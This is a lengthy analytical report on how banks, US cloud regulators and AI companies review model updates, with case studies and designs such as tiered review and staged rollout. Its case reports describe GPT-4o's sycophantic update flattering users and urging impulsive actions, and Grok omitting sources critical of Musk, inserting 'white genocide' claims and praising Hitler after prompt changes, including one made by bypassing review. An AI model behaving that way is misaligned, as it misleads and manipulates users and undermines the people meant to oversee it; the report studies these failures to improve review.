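| Understates risk | €3.2 billion | €4.0 billion | €3.92 billion | €4.0 billion |
| Correctly lowers risk weights | €3.2 billion | €4.0 billion | €3.92 billion | €3.2 billion |
| Correctly raises risk weights | €4.8 billion | €4.0 billion | €4.8 billion | €4.8 billion |

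With no review, the self-serving update would save the bank €800 million in capital. The floor reduces this to €80 million, and an inspection could eliminate the rest. For the third update, the old process could have left the bank €800 million short of the capital it needed throughout the wait, unless the ECB had already imposed a limitation. Under the new, faster process, the bank holds the right amount as soon as it releases the update.

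The bank with the second update bears most of the remaining cost of delay. It must hold €720 million more capital than it needs until the ECB inspects its model, and it could wait a long time because changes no longer trigger an inspection automatically. The wait may discourage banks from refining models that overestimate risk, but it doesn't make depositors less safe.

When the ECB announced the floor, it did not explain how it would treat several changes in a row. If each change could lower risk weights by 2% from the level set by the previous change, five uninspected changes could lower them by almost 10%. Measuring every change against the last inspected version would prevent this form of bio-creep.

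A floor on capital also doesn't improve the model's predictions. If the bank uses those predictions to decide whom to lend to and at what price, a faulty update could still lead to bad loans. The floor gives a bank no new reason to propose an update that would raise its capital requirement, so supervisors still have to find the models that understate risk and demand corrections.

For some changes, which it calls "sensitive cases", the ECB can still require an inspection before release. KPMG, which advises banks, points out that the term has no clear definition. It also warns that a later inspection could force a bank to reverse a change. That risk gives banks a reason to test an update properly, though reversing a change that has been in use for a year could be expensive.

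The greatest uncertainty is whether banks' internal control staff will check the models properly. They work for the banks that benefit from lower capital requirements, and similar staff were in place when inspectors found the deficiencies that Beyer and Kund studied. The ECB responds that its earlier review and an EBA programme to repair banks' models have since substantially improved the models and the internal controls. If so, the lighter process is possible largely because of the old inspections.

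### Fewer changes classed as material

The EBA has also proposed rules that would classify fewer changes as material. A bank that improves its data and recalibrates a model, or adds a new risk factor, would often only have to notify the supervisor in advance. A fundamental redesign, such as replacing a simple statistical formula with a neural network, would still need approval.

Other changes would need approval if they reduced the bank's risk-weighted assets by more than a set threshold. The two main thresholds are 1.5% for the bank as a whole and 15% for the loans the model covers. A correction that raises capital requirements does not trigger either one, so the heaviest review falls on the updates that banks have the strongest motive to distort.

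The EBA considered relying on such thresholds alone. It estimated that this would have removed about 70% of the previous three years' material changes, which suggests that most changes needing approval had not reduced capital by much. It rejected the idea because some fundamental changes show their effects only at another stage of the business cycle. A new model might produce the same risk weights as the old one in a good year and far lower ones in a recession.

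Thresholds also give banks a reason to split a large change into several small ones. The EBA would therefore make banks count similar modifications to one model as a single change. If a bank revised its treatment of property used as collateral and later did the same for other collateral, it would have to add the effects together. The rule would stop banks from avoiding review this way, but it would also prevent them from getting lighter treatment by releasing a change in smaller steps. The rule would have an exception for changes that take more than a year to introduce, if the bank notifies the supervisor of its plan.

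Some respondents wanted the EBA to exempt routine recalibrations, or at least treat them more lightly, and warned that the rules could deter banks from using machine learning. The EBA replied that EU law requires banks to report every change, although adding the latest year of data usually requires only a notification afterwards. It also does not expect banks to need frequent updates, because credit risk is not supposed to change quickly. If that is right, bank models drift slowly unless there is an abrupt event such as a recession.

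The EBA's proposals apply only once the EU has endorsed and published them, as KPMG notes, so they did not automatically take effect with the ECB's reform.

There are no results yet from either change. By early December 2026, the ECB's new process had been in force for only two months, and no figures had appeared on approval times or on what inspectors found in models that banks had already released. The ECB has promised progress updates in its annual reports. A rise or fall in the share of inspected models that understate risk would be a useful test.

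### Cloud services for the US government

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for cloud services used by US agencies. These services run on the provider's computers, so the provider can change the software for all its customers at once. Business customers usually get an improvement as soon as the provider releases it, but for many years government customers had to approve significant changes first.

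A change was significant if it was likely to substantially affect the system's security or privacy. Adding a new technology or an outside service could count. Providers had to give 30 days' notice and request approval, according to the National Law Review (2025), and an agency could suspend or revoke the authorisation of a provider that did not. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which describes the old process, exempts only routine, recurring changes from agency approval. Ignyte, a company that sells compliance software, says approval could take three to four months.

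In April 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* proposed replacing most of these approvals with notifications. It described the old process as a "devastating bottleneck" that slowed the government's adoption of new technology, raised its costs and made cloud services less secure by obstructing improvements. It also argued that no single agency should be able to block an improvement that other agencies could use. When many customers share a service, the most cautious reviewer can keep it out of date for all of them.

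FedRAMP also objected that prior approval has historically been one of the largest incentives for providers to run separate versions of their services for government (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). A separate version lets a company update its service for everyone else while government users wait. The company avoids most of the harm from a slow review, so it has less reason to push for a faster one, and the customers that the review was meant to protect are left with an outdated service.

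It is therefore plausible that approval left agencies with older software and AI models, but FedRAMP gave no figures for how far behind they were. It also did not compare the security of the government and commercial versions. A provider may have other reasons to keep government data on a separate system, and a version that changes less often may fail less often. FedRAMP is a reliable source on the complaints about its process, but it offered no evidence for its claim that the process reduced security.

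### What notification changed

FedRAMP made the notification process widely available as an option in February 2026 and hoped that most providers on its older authorisation route would adopt it by the end of the year. The rules it issued in June, *Significant Change Notification* (2026), make the process mandatory for existing services from January 2027, with a grace period until June for those on the older route. The provider decides which category a change belongs to.

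| Category | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular patches and ordinary code improvements | No notification |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing government data to new services | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on government data | Notify 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
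| Change of certification class | Moving the service to a different security class | Obtain a new assessment |

The wait has shortened most for adaptive changes. If Ignyte's estimate is right, agencies might have waited three or four months for a new model that they can now get immediately. The wait has shortened less for transformative changes, which still take 30 business days, or about six weeks. But providers know in advance how long they will wait, and FedRAMP's rules don't require any agency to approve the change.

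FedRAMP's final June rules are lighter than its 2025 proposal, which would have forbidden transformative changes unless an independent assessor agreed to them. Now a provider "should" consult an assessor beforehand, and only if the change raises security questions that need human judgement. The final rules also omit the proposal's recommendation to opt agencies out of transformative changes automatically where possible, which would have let them keep the old version while they examined the new one.

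These rules protect data and barely address the quality of a model's answers. Suppose an agency uses a chatbot to explain benefit rules, and the provider adds a new model that is more likely to get them wrong. If government data stays within the same services, the change could count as adaptive, and the agency might not hear of it until two weeks after it was finished. The provider might treat a regular retraining as routine and send no notification. Under the old process, reviewers would have learned of a significant change in advance, but they too were looking for security problems and might not have tested the chatbot's answers.

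Because providers classify their own changes, they could label a major change as a minor one to avoid heavier review. To discourage this, FedRAMP requires them to keep records of each decision and produce them on request. It can also require a provider to go back to getting approval before making changes, as part of a formal plan to correct failings. In an emergency, providers can make even a transformative change first and complete the notifications and assessment later, so they need not wait six weeks to fix a dangerous security flaw.

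## Case reports: how AI companies review updates and what went wrong

The companies that build chatbots mostly review their own updates. The maker of a hospital model may need a regulator's clearance for a retrained version, but OpenAI's staff can decide to change the personality of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for checking their models for severe dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. How much review an update gets depends largely on whether these frameworks cover it.

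### Which updates get the fullest testing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers any new or updated model that could plausibly reach a danger threshold the company has not already planned for, including every frontier model (one of its most advanced) that OpenAI plans to release. Covered updates to existing models include those that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. They also include changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers train it further on their own data, if those changes mean OpenAI's earlier safety reports no longer apply.

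OpenAI first runs a covered model through automated tests for dangerous capabilities. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's safety leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as tests by outside experts. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Most further training gets less scrutiny. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already placed below its "High" danger threshold, the framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe the model has become significantly more capable.

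Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes its main risk analysis every three to six months instead of with each release. Each report covers all its publicly available models. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The chief executive and another senior officer approve each regular report. Outside review is automatic only if a report leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar. The schedule governs publication, so Anthropic may test its models more often than it reports on them.

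Google DeepMind's rules resemble OpenAI's. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

The table compares how the OpenAI and Anthropic policies treat four kinds of change.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
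|---|---|---|
| New, much more capable model | Full set of tests for dangerous capabilities | Separate published risk analysis |
| Further training with little gain in capability | No additional measures in most cases | Covered in the next regular report |
| New system prompt | No extra review unless an earlier safety report no longer applies | No specific trigger |
| Changed safety filter | No extra review unless an earlier safety report no longer applies | Noteworthy changes reported, usually in the next regular report |

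Reserving the heaviest review for the largest gains in capability keeps small updates easy to release, so teams have little reason to save them up. But a company can't know whether an update has made a model unexpectedly capable without testing it at least briefly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company complies with new laws, says OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model, but doesn't commit to running them every time.

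The larger gap is that an update can change how a model treats people without making it any more capable. A chatbot that starts to encourage its users' delusions may score the same as before on tests of biology and hacking. Companies have other checks for behaviour, but these frameworks barely cover them.

### What the law requires for a modified model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both treat a "substantially modified" frontier model much like a new one. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases either. According to Mayer Brown (2025), California's report gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* adds that the report must summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's original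 law did not require a transparency report, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators added the requirement to match California's.

Nobody has to approve the report, and the developer can publish it on the day of release. In the earlier formula, these laws raise the cost of each update (*K*) but not the delay (*L*). California also requires generative AI developers to publish documentation about their training data when they release a substantial modification, according to the legislature's summary of *SB 53* (2025).

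Developers have considerable freedom to decide which modifications are substantial. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a large developer's safety framework must address when a model has changed enough to require disclosures. A company could set a high threshold to avoid writing reports, but it would have to publish that threshold. *Out of Control* points out that SB 53 clearly applies when the original developer modifies a model, but it is less clear whether the law applies when someone else does.

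The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a report on each model's most serious risks. Under OpenAI's plan for following the code, the company will update a model's report if it has reason to believe that the grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. Further training that materially changes the model's capabilities could be such a reason. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the report. It won't do so if:

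- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code.

Under the last exemption, a company compares a model with an earlier one whose risks it has already accepted. This avoids repeating months of work for a minor variant, but small losses could add up (bio-creep) if each exempted model became the standard for the next.

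The code does cover "harmful manipulation" (the deliberate distortion of people's behaviour), a danger close to the GPT-4o case. OpenAI says many of these risks are best handled by monitoring a model after release instead of testing it beforehand. An update that made a chatbot more manipulative might therefore reach users before anyone measured the change.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

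In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually detailed account of a failed review, says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check:

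- **Automated tests** measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's personality and general usefulness.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model to judge whether it behaved as intended.
- **Safety tests** looked mainly for help that the model might give to malicious users, and for bad answers in high-stakes conversations such as those about suicide.
- **A trial with a small number of users** compared how people rated and used the old and new versions.

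The automated tests looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

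The user trial couldn't have settled the matter, because people tend to enjoy agreement and may give better ratings to a model that flatters them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which it believes weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check. The trial therefore used much the same measure that had probably helped cause the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

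Batching probably contributed as well. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into a single update. This one included changes to how the model used ratings, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. In theory, large releases are riskier because changes can interfere with each other in this way. However, there is no sign in OpenAI's account that a burdensome review led it to combine them. It may have combined them simply because evaluating one model takes less work than evaluating ten.

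More of the same review would probably not have helped. Another month of OpenAI's trial could have simply produced more evidence that people like flattery, and the full set of tests for dangerous capabilities would not have measured sycophancy. A test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, and so might a rule that let uneasy testers stop a release. Neither needed much time. OpenAI also already had a standard to test against. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's published guidelines for its models had a section on avoiding sycophancy.

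OpenAI limited the harm by responding quickly. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal data showed that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the bad behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Users presumably lost the update's good changes along with the bad ones.

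A more gradual release might have reduced the harm further. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so if OpenAI had limited the update to 5% of them until the problem became clear, about 25 million people would have been exposed in a week. But the earlier trial had also involved only some users and had raised no alarm, so a gradual release helps only if the company measures the right thing or enough people complain.

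OpenAI said it would now treat behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a release. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early. These changes make the review heavier mostly by widening what it covers. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If the company took that literally and gave every change the same full review, it would have a strong reason to make fewer, larger updates.

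### Three changes to Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and one version replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, three changes to Grok went badly wrong. According to xAI, none of them involved retraining the model.

| Date | Change | Result | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The system prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Grok left these sources out of its answers | An employee made the change without asking anyone |
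| May 14 | The prompt told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone bypassed the review process |
| July 7 | A software update switched old instructions back on | Grok praised Adolf Hitler and described how to break into a user's home | xAI said it tests updates extensively, but this fault got through |

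Users discovered the February change because xAI let them see Grok's system prompt. People on X pointed out the new sentence, and the company removed it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the employee had thought the change would help, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Babuschkin also said the system was "working as it should", since the open prompt had exposed the problem. The public was reviewing the change after its release. This worked for a blatant instruction in plain English, but readers can't easily predict the effect of a subtler one. A colleague could have caught this sentence with a quick look before release.

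By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, the company said someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

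A more demanding review would not have stopped someone who skipped it, and xAI had no technical lock to make the review unavoidable. The incident is the clearest known case of a change escaping an AI company's review, but it does not show that heavy review drives people to evade it, because xAI did not say who made the change, why they did it or how they got past the process. Whoever made it may have wanted to avoid a slow procedure, or may have known that any reviewer would say no, in which case a quicker review would not have helped.

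The July failure was different because the change looked like ordinary software maintenance. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called it "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. She said the update had affected the software connecting Grok to X and reactivated old instructions, including one to strictly reflect the tone of users' posts. The underlying model had not changed. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

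No amount of testing the model alone could have revealed this fault, but running the complete bot on a few hundred real posts, including some extremist ones, might have caught it in minutes. A change outside the part that seemed most dangerous caused the failure, much as with CrowdStrike's content files. Lim said xAI had since added more pre-release tests.

The failure may not have been entirely accidental. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had edited Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). If that edit contributed, a reviewer would have had to challenge a policy the company had chosen, which is much harder than spotting a bug. An employee is poorly placed to do this when the owner wants the policy, and heavier internal review would not change that.

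Prompt changes caused the first two failures, but they are also useful for repairs. OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery while it prepared the full rollback. A week after the July failure, xAI used prompt changes to fix two problems in its new model, Grok 4, including its tendency to search for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own (Willison, 2025). Requiring weeks of testing for every prompt change might have prevented the February change, but it would also have delayed these repairs.

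### Why incidents are a biased sample

These cases can't show whether faulty updates do more harm than delayed ones, because only faulty updates make news. Millions of people saw Grok's posts or ChatGPT's flattery, and journalists could identify the exact update responsible. When a company holds back a good update, its users keep getting the same answers as before, and few know that a better version exists.

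The failures that draw the most attention are not always the most harmful, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 people in a mental health crisis write to a chatbot each week, and it gives 2% of them a dangerous answer. The company has a new version that would cut this to 1%, but reviews it for six weeks. The delay leads to 6,000 more dangerous answers. A second company, with the same number of users in crisis, skips the review and releases a faulty version that raises the rate from 2% to 5%, then withdraws it after four days. That causes about 1,700 more dangerous answers. The second company would face headlines and perhaps a hearing in Congress, although the first company's delay led to more than three times as many dangerous answers.

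News coverage also leaves out the successes of review. If expert testers at OpenAI had persuaded the company to drop the April update, there would have been no incident to report. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Outsiders do not know how many others it rejected, or whether the less publicized updates had milder versions of the same fault.

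The explanations also come from the companies themselves. OpenAI admitted to a bad decision by its own managers, which makes its account more believable. xAI blamed an employee, an unauthorised change and a bug, none of which reflects on its leadership. It also released too little information for outsiders to check its account.

### Relabelled releases and frozen versions

Delayed updates rarely make news, and there is little other evidence that AI companies and their customers respond to burdensome review in the ways theory predicts.

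The best examples of possible relabelling come from early 2025. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limitations. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", and it published a card in April. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its equivalent of a model card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

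In both cases the label affected what the companies published, but not necessarily what they tested. Google said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety. OpenAI's explanation was consistent with its framework, which focuses on the most capable models. No public evidence shows that either company chose the label to avoid work. Still, users of an "experimental" model face the same risks as users of any other model, and in these cases they had less information about those risks.

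Other companies may skip safety documentation without calling the model experimental. The Office of Senator John Hickenlooper complained that xAI had launched Grok 4 without any documentation of its safety testing. New laws make both practices harder. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act defines a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it. Calling such a model "experimental" therefore does not exempt it. A company can still argue that an update is not a substantial modification.

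Businesses that buy access to a model are more likely to freeze their version than the companies that build it are. OpenAI and other developers offer dated versions that stay the same until the developer retires them, and customers can "pin" their software to one. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims might pin a version because, before each switch, it would have to repeat its accuracy checks, adjust its prompts and get its compliance department's approval. If that takes four months and the developer releases a new version every three, a newer version will always come out before the insurer finishes switching.

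Pinning to a fixed model version protects customers from regressions, such as the formatting changes that stopped GPT-4's code from running. A business pinned to an older version of GPT-4o would also have avoided the flattery introduced in April 2025, but it would miss improvements, including better resistance to jailbreaks. It is unknown how many customers stay on old versions because of the effort of checking new ones. Some stay for reasons unrelated to review, such as price or habit. Others prefer the old model's personality, as many users complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

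### Government checks and company pauses in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to intervene before major releases. An executive order called for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before public release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that it has become a licensing system in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

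A 30-day wait matters more for chatbots than for most medical models because new chatbot versions arrive faster. Suppose a company finishes a better version every two months. With no wait, the version in use is one month old on average. A one-month wait raises that to two months, which doubles the loss from staleness even if the company releases just as often. Whether this makes users less safe depends on what the new versions improve. If they are mainly more capable, users lose convenience and the government gains time to look for dangers. If they also resist misuse better, the wait leaves a known weakness in place for longer.

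There is no public evidence so far that the scheme has led companies to combine updates into fewer releases. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme in early November, according to the news site The Information. For the same reason, it is unclear how much an existing model must change before the government expects to see it. A company unsure of this threshold might submit everything, or keep each change small enough to argue that the model is not new.

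The 19 days without Anthropic's two models could be a useful test of staleness, since customers had to go back to older models on a known date. Researchers could compare error rates or successful attacks before, during and after the withdrawal. So far, nobody has published such figures.

AI companies have also delayed models by choice. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

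This pause in releases is for safety, but it isn't clear that it leaves users with a stale model, since a more capable model with inadequate filters may not be better overall. The length of the pause depends on how quickly Anthropic can improve the filters, so anything that slows filter updates also delays the new models.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate does not measure the value of the security and alignment work that Anthropic plans to do in those six weeks.

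A pause can affect safety work too, as OpenAI's experience in the summer shows. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company halted reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI had just had a security incident involving the AI firm Hugging Face, and it had early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. The largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account in August.

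Many other jobs involving Astra also had to stop until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment work, which means some research that could make its models safer had been paused too.

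## Review designs that let safe updates through quickly

A blanket pause holds back safe updates along with dangerous ones, and so does a review that treats every update alike. Other designs reduce the work of reviewing ordinary updates or limit the damage a bad update can do. Two less common designs also examine the model already in use, which most reviews accept without checking.

### Sorting changes by risk

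Under this design, a rule assigns each update to a tier before anyone reviews it. Routine updates go out immediately because reviewers have already approved that kind of update, as under FDA's predetermined change control plans. Reviewers examine other updates more closely the more harm they could do. Developers then have much less reason to batch updates, and reviewers have more time for dangerous ones. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake in change approval.

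US bank regulators take a similar approach to models as a whole. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, ties the rigour of checks to how much of a bank's business depends on a model and what the bank uses it for. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to list it and watch its performance. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't cover generative AI.

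The best evidence for risk tiers comes from a randomised trial at Meta. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, used a language model to score how likely each code change was to cause an incident, and studied more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%. The intervention added a reviewer chosen for their knowledge of the code, and warned the change's author if they tried to release it without that reviewer's approval or a plan for reversing it safely. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason, which the system logged.

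The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. However, the trial measured success by the risk score, and an author might lower the score without making the change safer. The trial also excluded configuration changes, and CrowdStrike classified the file that crashed its customers' computers as configuration.

Meta says the same scoring system has helped it eliminate major code freezes, the periods when it let almost nobody release changes. Meta replaced those freezes with sorting changes by risk.

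Tiered review fails when a dangerous change is put in a light tier. A developer may misjudge the change, as CrowdStrike did, or mislabel it to avoid work. Random audits can deter mislabelling. If 5% of the changes in the light tier belong in a heavier one, an auditor who checks 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one.

### Peer review and automated tests

DORA recommends that a colleague approve each change while automated tests check it, without approval from an outside board. The development system records who approved each change, which satisfies rules that forbid people to release their own work alone. Review then takes minutes or hours because changes don't have to wait for a committee to meet, so small releases become practical.

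For the reasons given earlier, the DORA surveys can't show that this switch prevents failures. A second trial by Paraspatki and colleagues, on more than 5,000 risky changes, suggests that it matters which colleague reviews a change. Reviewers picked for recent experience with the code and its author left 9.94% more comments than those picked by the old method, with no significant slowdown. However, more comments don't necessarily mean fewer faults.

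Automated tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, which is how CrowdStrike's mismatched fields got through. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that engineers wrote a check that counts the fields on the day of the crash and had it in use eight days later. The check would have caught the mismatch before release. After an incident, adding a test can therefore be better than adding an approver, because the test takes almost no effort to run on later updates.

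Colleagues who review an update may also share its author's blind spots and deadline. Peer review is a weak safeguard when the whole company gains from a bad update, as a bank can when its model understates risk.

### Staged rollout and automatic reversal

In a staged rollout, or canary release, a small share of users get the new version first. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives only 5% of requests, the overall failure rate is 1%. Software compares the two versions and restores the old one if the new one does worse.

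Staged rollout reduces the harm from each faulty update, so a lighter check before release may be enough. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that widens a release automatically while its measurements stay good. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a statistical test that Netflix engineers can check continuously. Checking an ordinary test repeatedly as data arrive would produce too many false alarms and stop good updates.

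There is little evidence on how many incidents canary releases prevent. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud, which helped develop the software Waze uses.

The number of users needed depends on how rare the harm is. If a fault causes harm with probability *p* in each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* uses is:

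1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a harm occurs with probability *p* per use, it takes about 3/*p* uses to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 uses to detect, and about three people will have been harmed by then. A popular chatbot can reach 30,000 uses within minutes, but a hospital model that scores 200 patients a day would need 150 days.

This calculation assumes that the old version never causes the harm and that somebody recognises every case. If people recognise only one case in ten, the test needs 300,000 uses. If the old version already causes the harm once in 10,000 uses and the new one doubles the rate, the test needs about 235,000 uses of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

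Automatic reversal also requires a measurement that can detect the fault. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) notes that companies often lack reliable signals of quality when they release models. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update included many users but did not reveal the problem, because it measured whether they liked the answers.

Withdrawing a faulty update does not always undo the harm. CrowdStrike released its faulty file at 04:09 UTC and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes the file crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and recovery took days. If a first stage had limited the file to 1% of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged rollouts with a waiting period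 after each stage.

Long trials can also make deployed models stale. Google advises running only one canary trial at a time, so a team with month-long trials can release at most 12 updates a year and may start to batch them. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* measured this delay on 13 data streams. Each retrained model first handled one case in five and then all of them, while the system kept the old version ready. These two stages took more than half the time needed to complete an update.

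When retraining took few resources, removing the trial and the rollback that depended on it improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. The trial had delayed or rejected many updates that would have helped. But the experiment counted every wrong prediction equally, so it provides little evidence about uses where one rare error is a disaster. The result could also reverse if retraining took more resources, because the system retrained more often without the trial.

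### Running old and new versions side by side

A team can also run the new version on real cases without using its answers, so it can't harm anyone during the test. *TensorFlow-Serving* (2017), which describes Google's software for running models, explains how to copy a sample of requests to the new version and compare its predictions with the old version's. Google warns against the simpler method of replacing the old version and comparing results before and after, because something else may have changed at the same time.

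Running both versions on the same cases also makes small samples more informative. Only the cases where one version is right and the other wrong show which is better. The rule in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* calculates:

*z* = (errors corrected − errors introduced) / √(errors corrected + errors introduced)

Suppose that in 1,000 cases an update corrects 30 errors and introduces 20. Then *z* is about 1.4. The rule requires at least 1, so the update passes, although a version no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time. A conventional test would require about 1.6 and reject the update. A stricter threshold reduces the number of updates that pass by chance but delays more real improvements.

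Parallel running helps people judge sooner whether an update is better, but it can't show how people will respond to the update, because nurses never hear the new version's alarms and chatbot users never reply to its answers. In a hospital, the old version's alerts also change who survives, which can make an update look better than the old version when it is worse, as in the earlier example of the emergency team. Feng and colleagues say the best statistical remedy is to withhold predictions for randomly chosen patients, but its ethics need examination. For outcomes that take a long time to observe, they suggest tracking an earlier one, such as survival at 5 days instead of 30.

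### Deadlines for reviewers

A review deadline limits how long users wait for a better version and gives the developer a known date to plan around. EU banks already have a form of this for less important model changes, since their supervisor has two months to object.

The most important choice is what happens to an update if the review deadline passes without a decision. Automatic approval can expose users to a bad update, while automatic rejection can keep a good one from them. A compromise is a limited release, such as to 1% of users or under a restriction like the ECB's capital floor. The trial in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* rejects the new version if the answers needed to judge it don't arrive in time.

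Direct evidence on review deadlines for AI updates is lacking. US drug regulation has had target review times since 1992, when Congress also let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviews. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that the average number of approvals under priority review has more than doubled since then. But that increase reflects the use of a faster route and doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines on speed or safety.

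If reviewers are already overloaded, as in Reinertsen's queueing model, a deadline could force them to rush or to refuse applications for minor reasons. Deadlines are safer when they come with more staff or fewer updates to review.

### A fast route for urgent safety fixes

Some updates, such as a filter that blocks a jailbreak already spreading online, can't wait for ordinary review. An emergency route lets the team release the fix first and have it reviewed afterwards. The Federal Reserve recognizes in its guidance that a bank may have to use a model before validating it, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. Meta's warning screen similarly lets urgent fixes through and records who used this option.

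The main weakness is that the later review may never happen. Drug regulators sometimes approve medicines on early evidence if the company promises further studies. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* found that 61% of these obligations in Europe and 40% in the United States were late. Regulators rarely used their powers to enforce them, so companies risked little by delaying once a drug was on sale.

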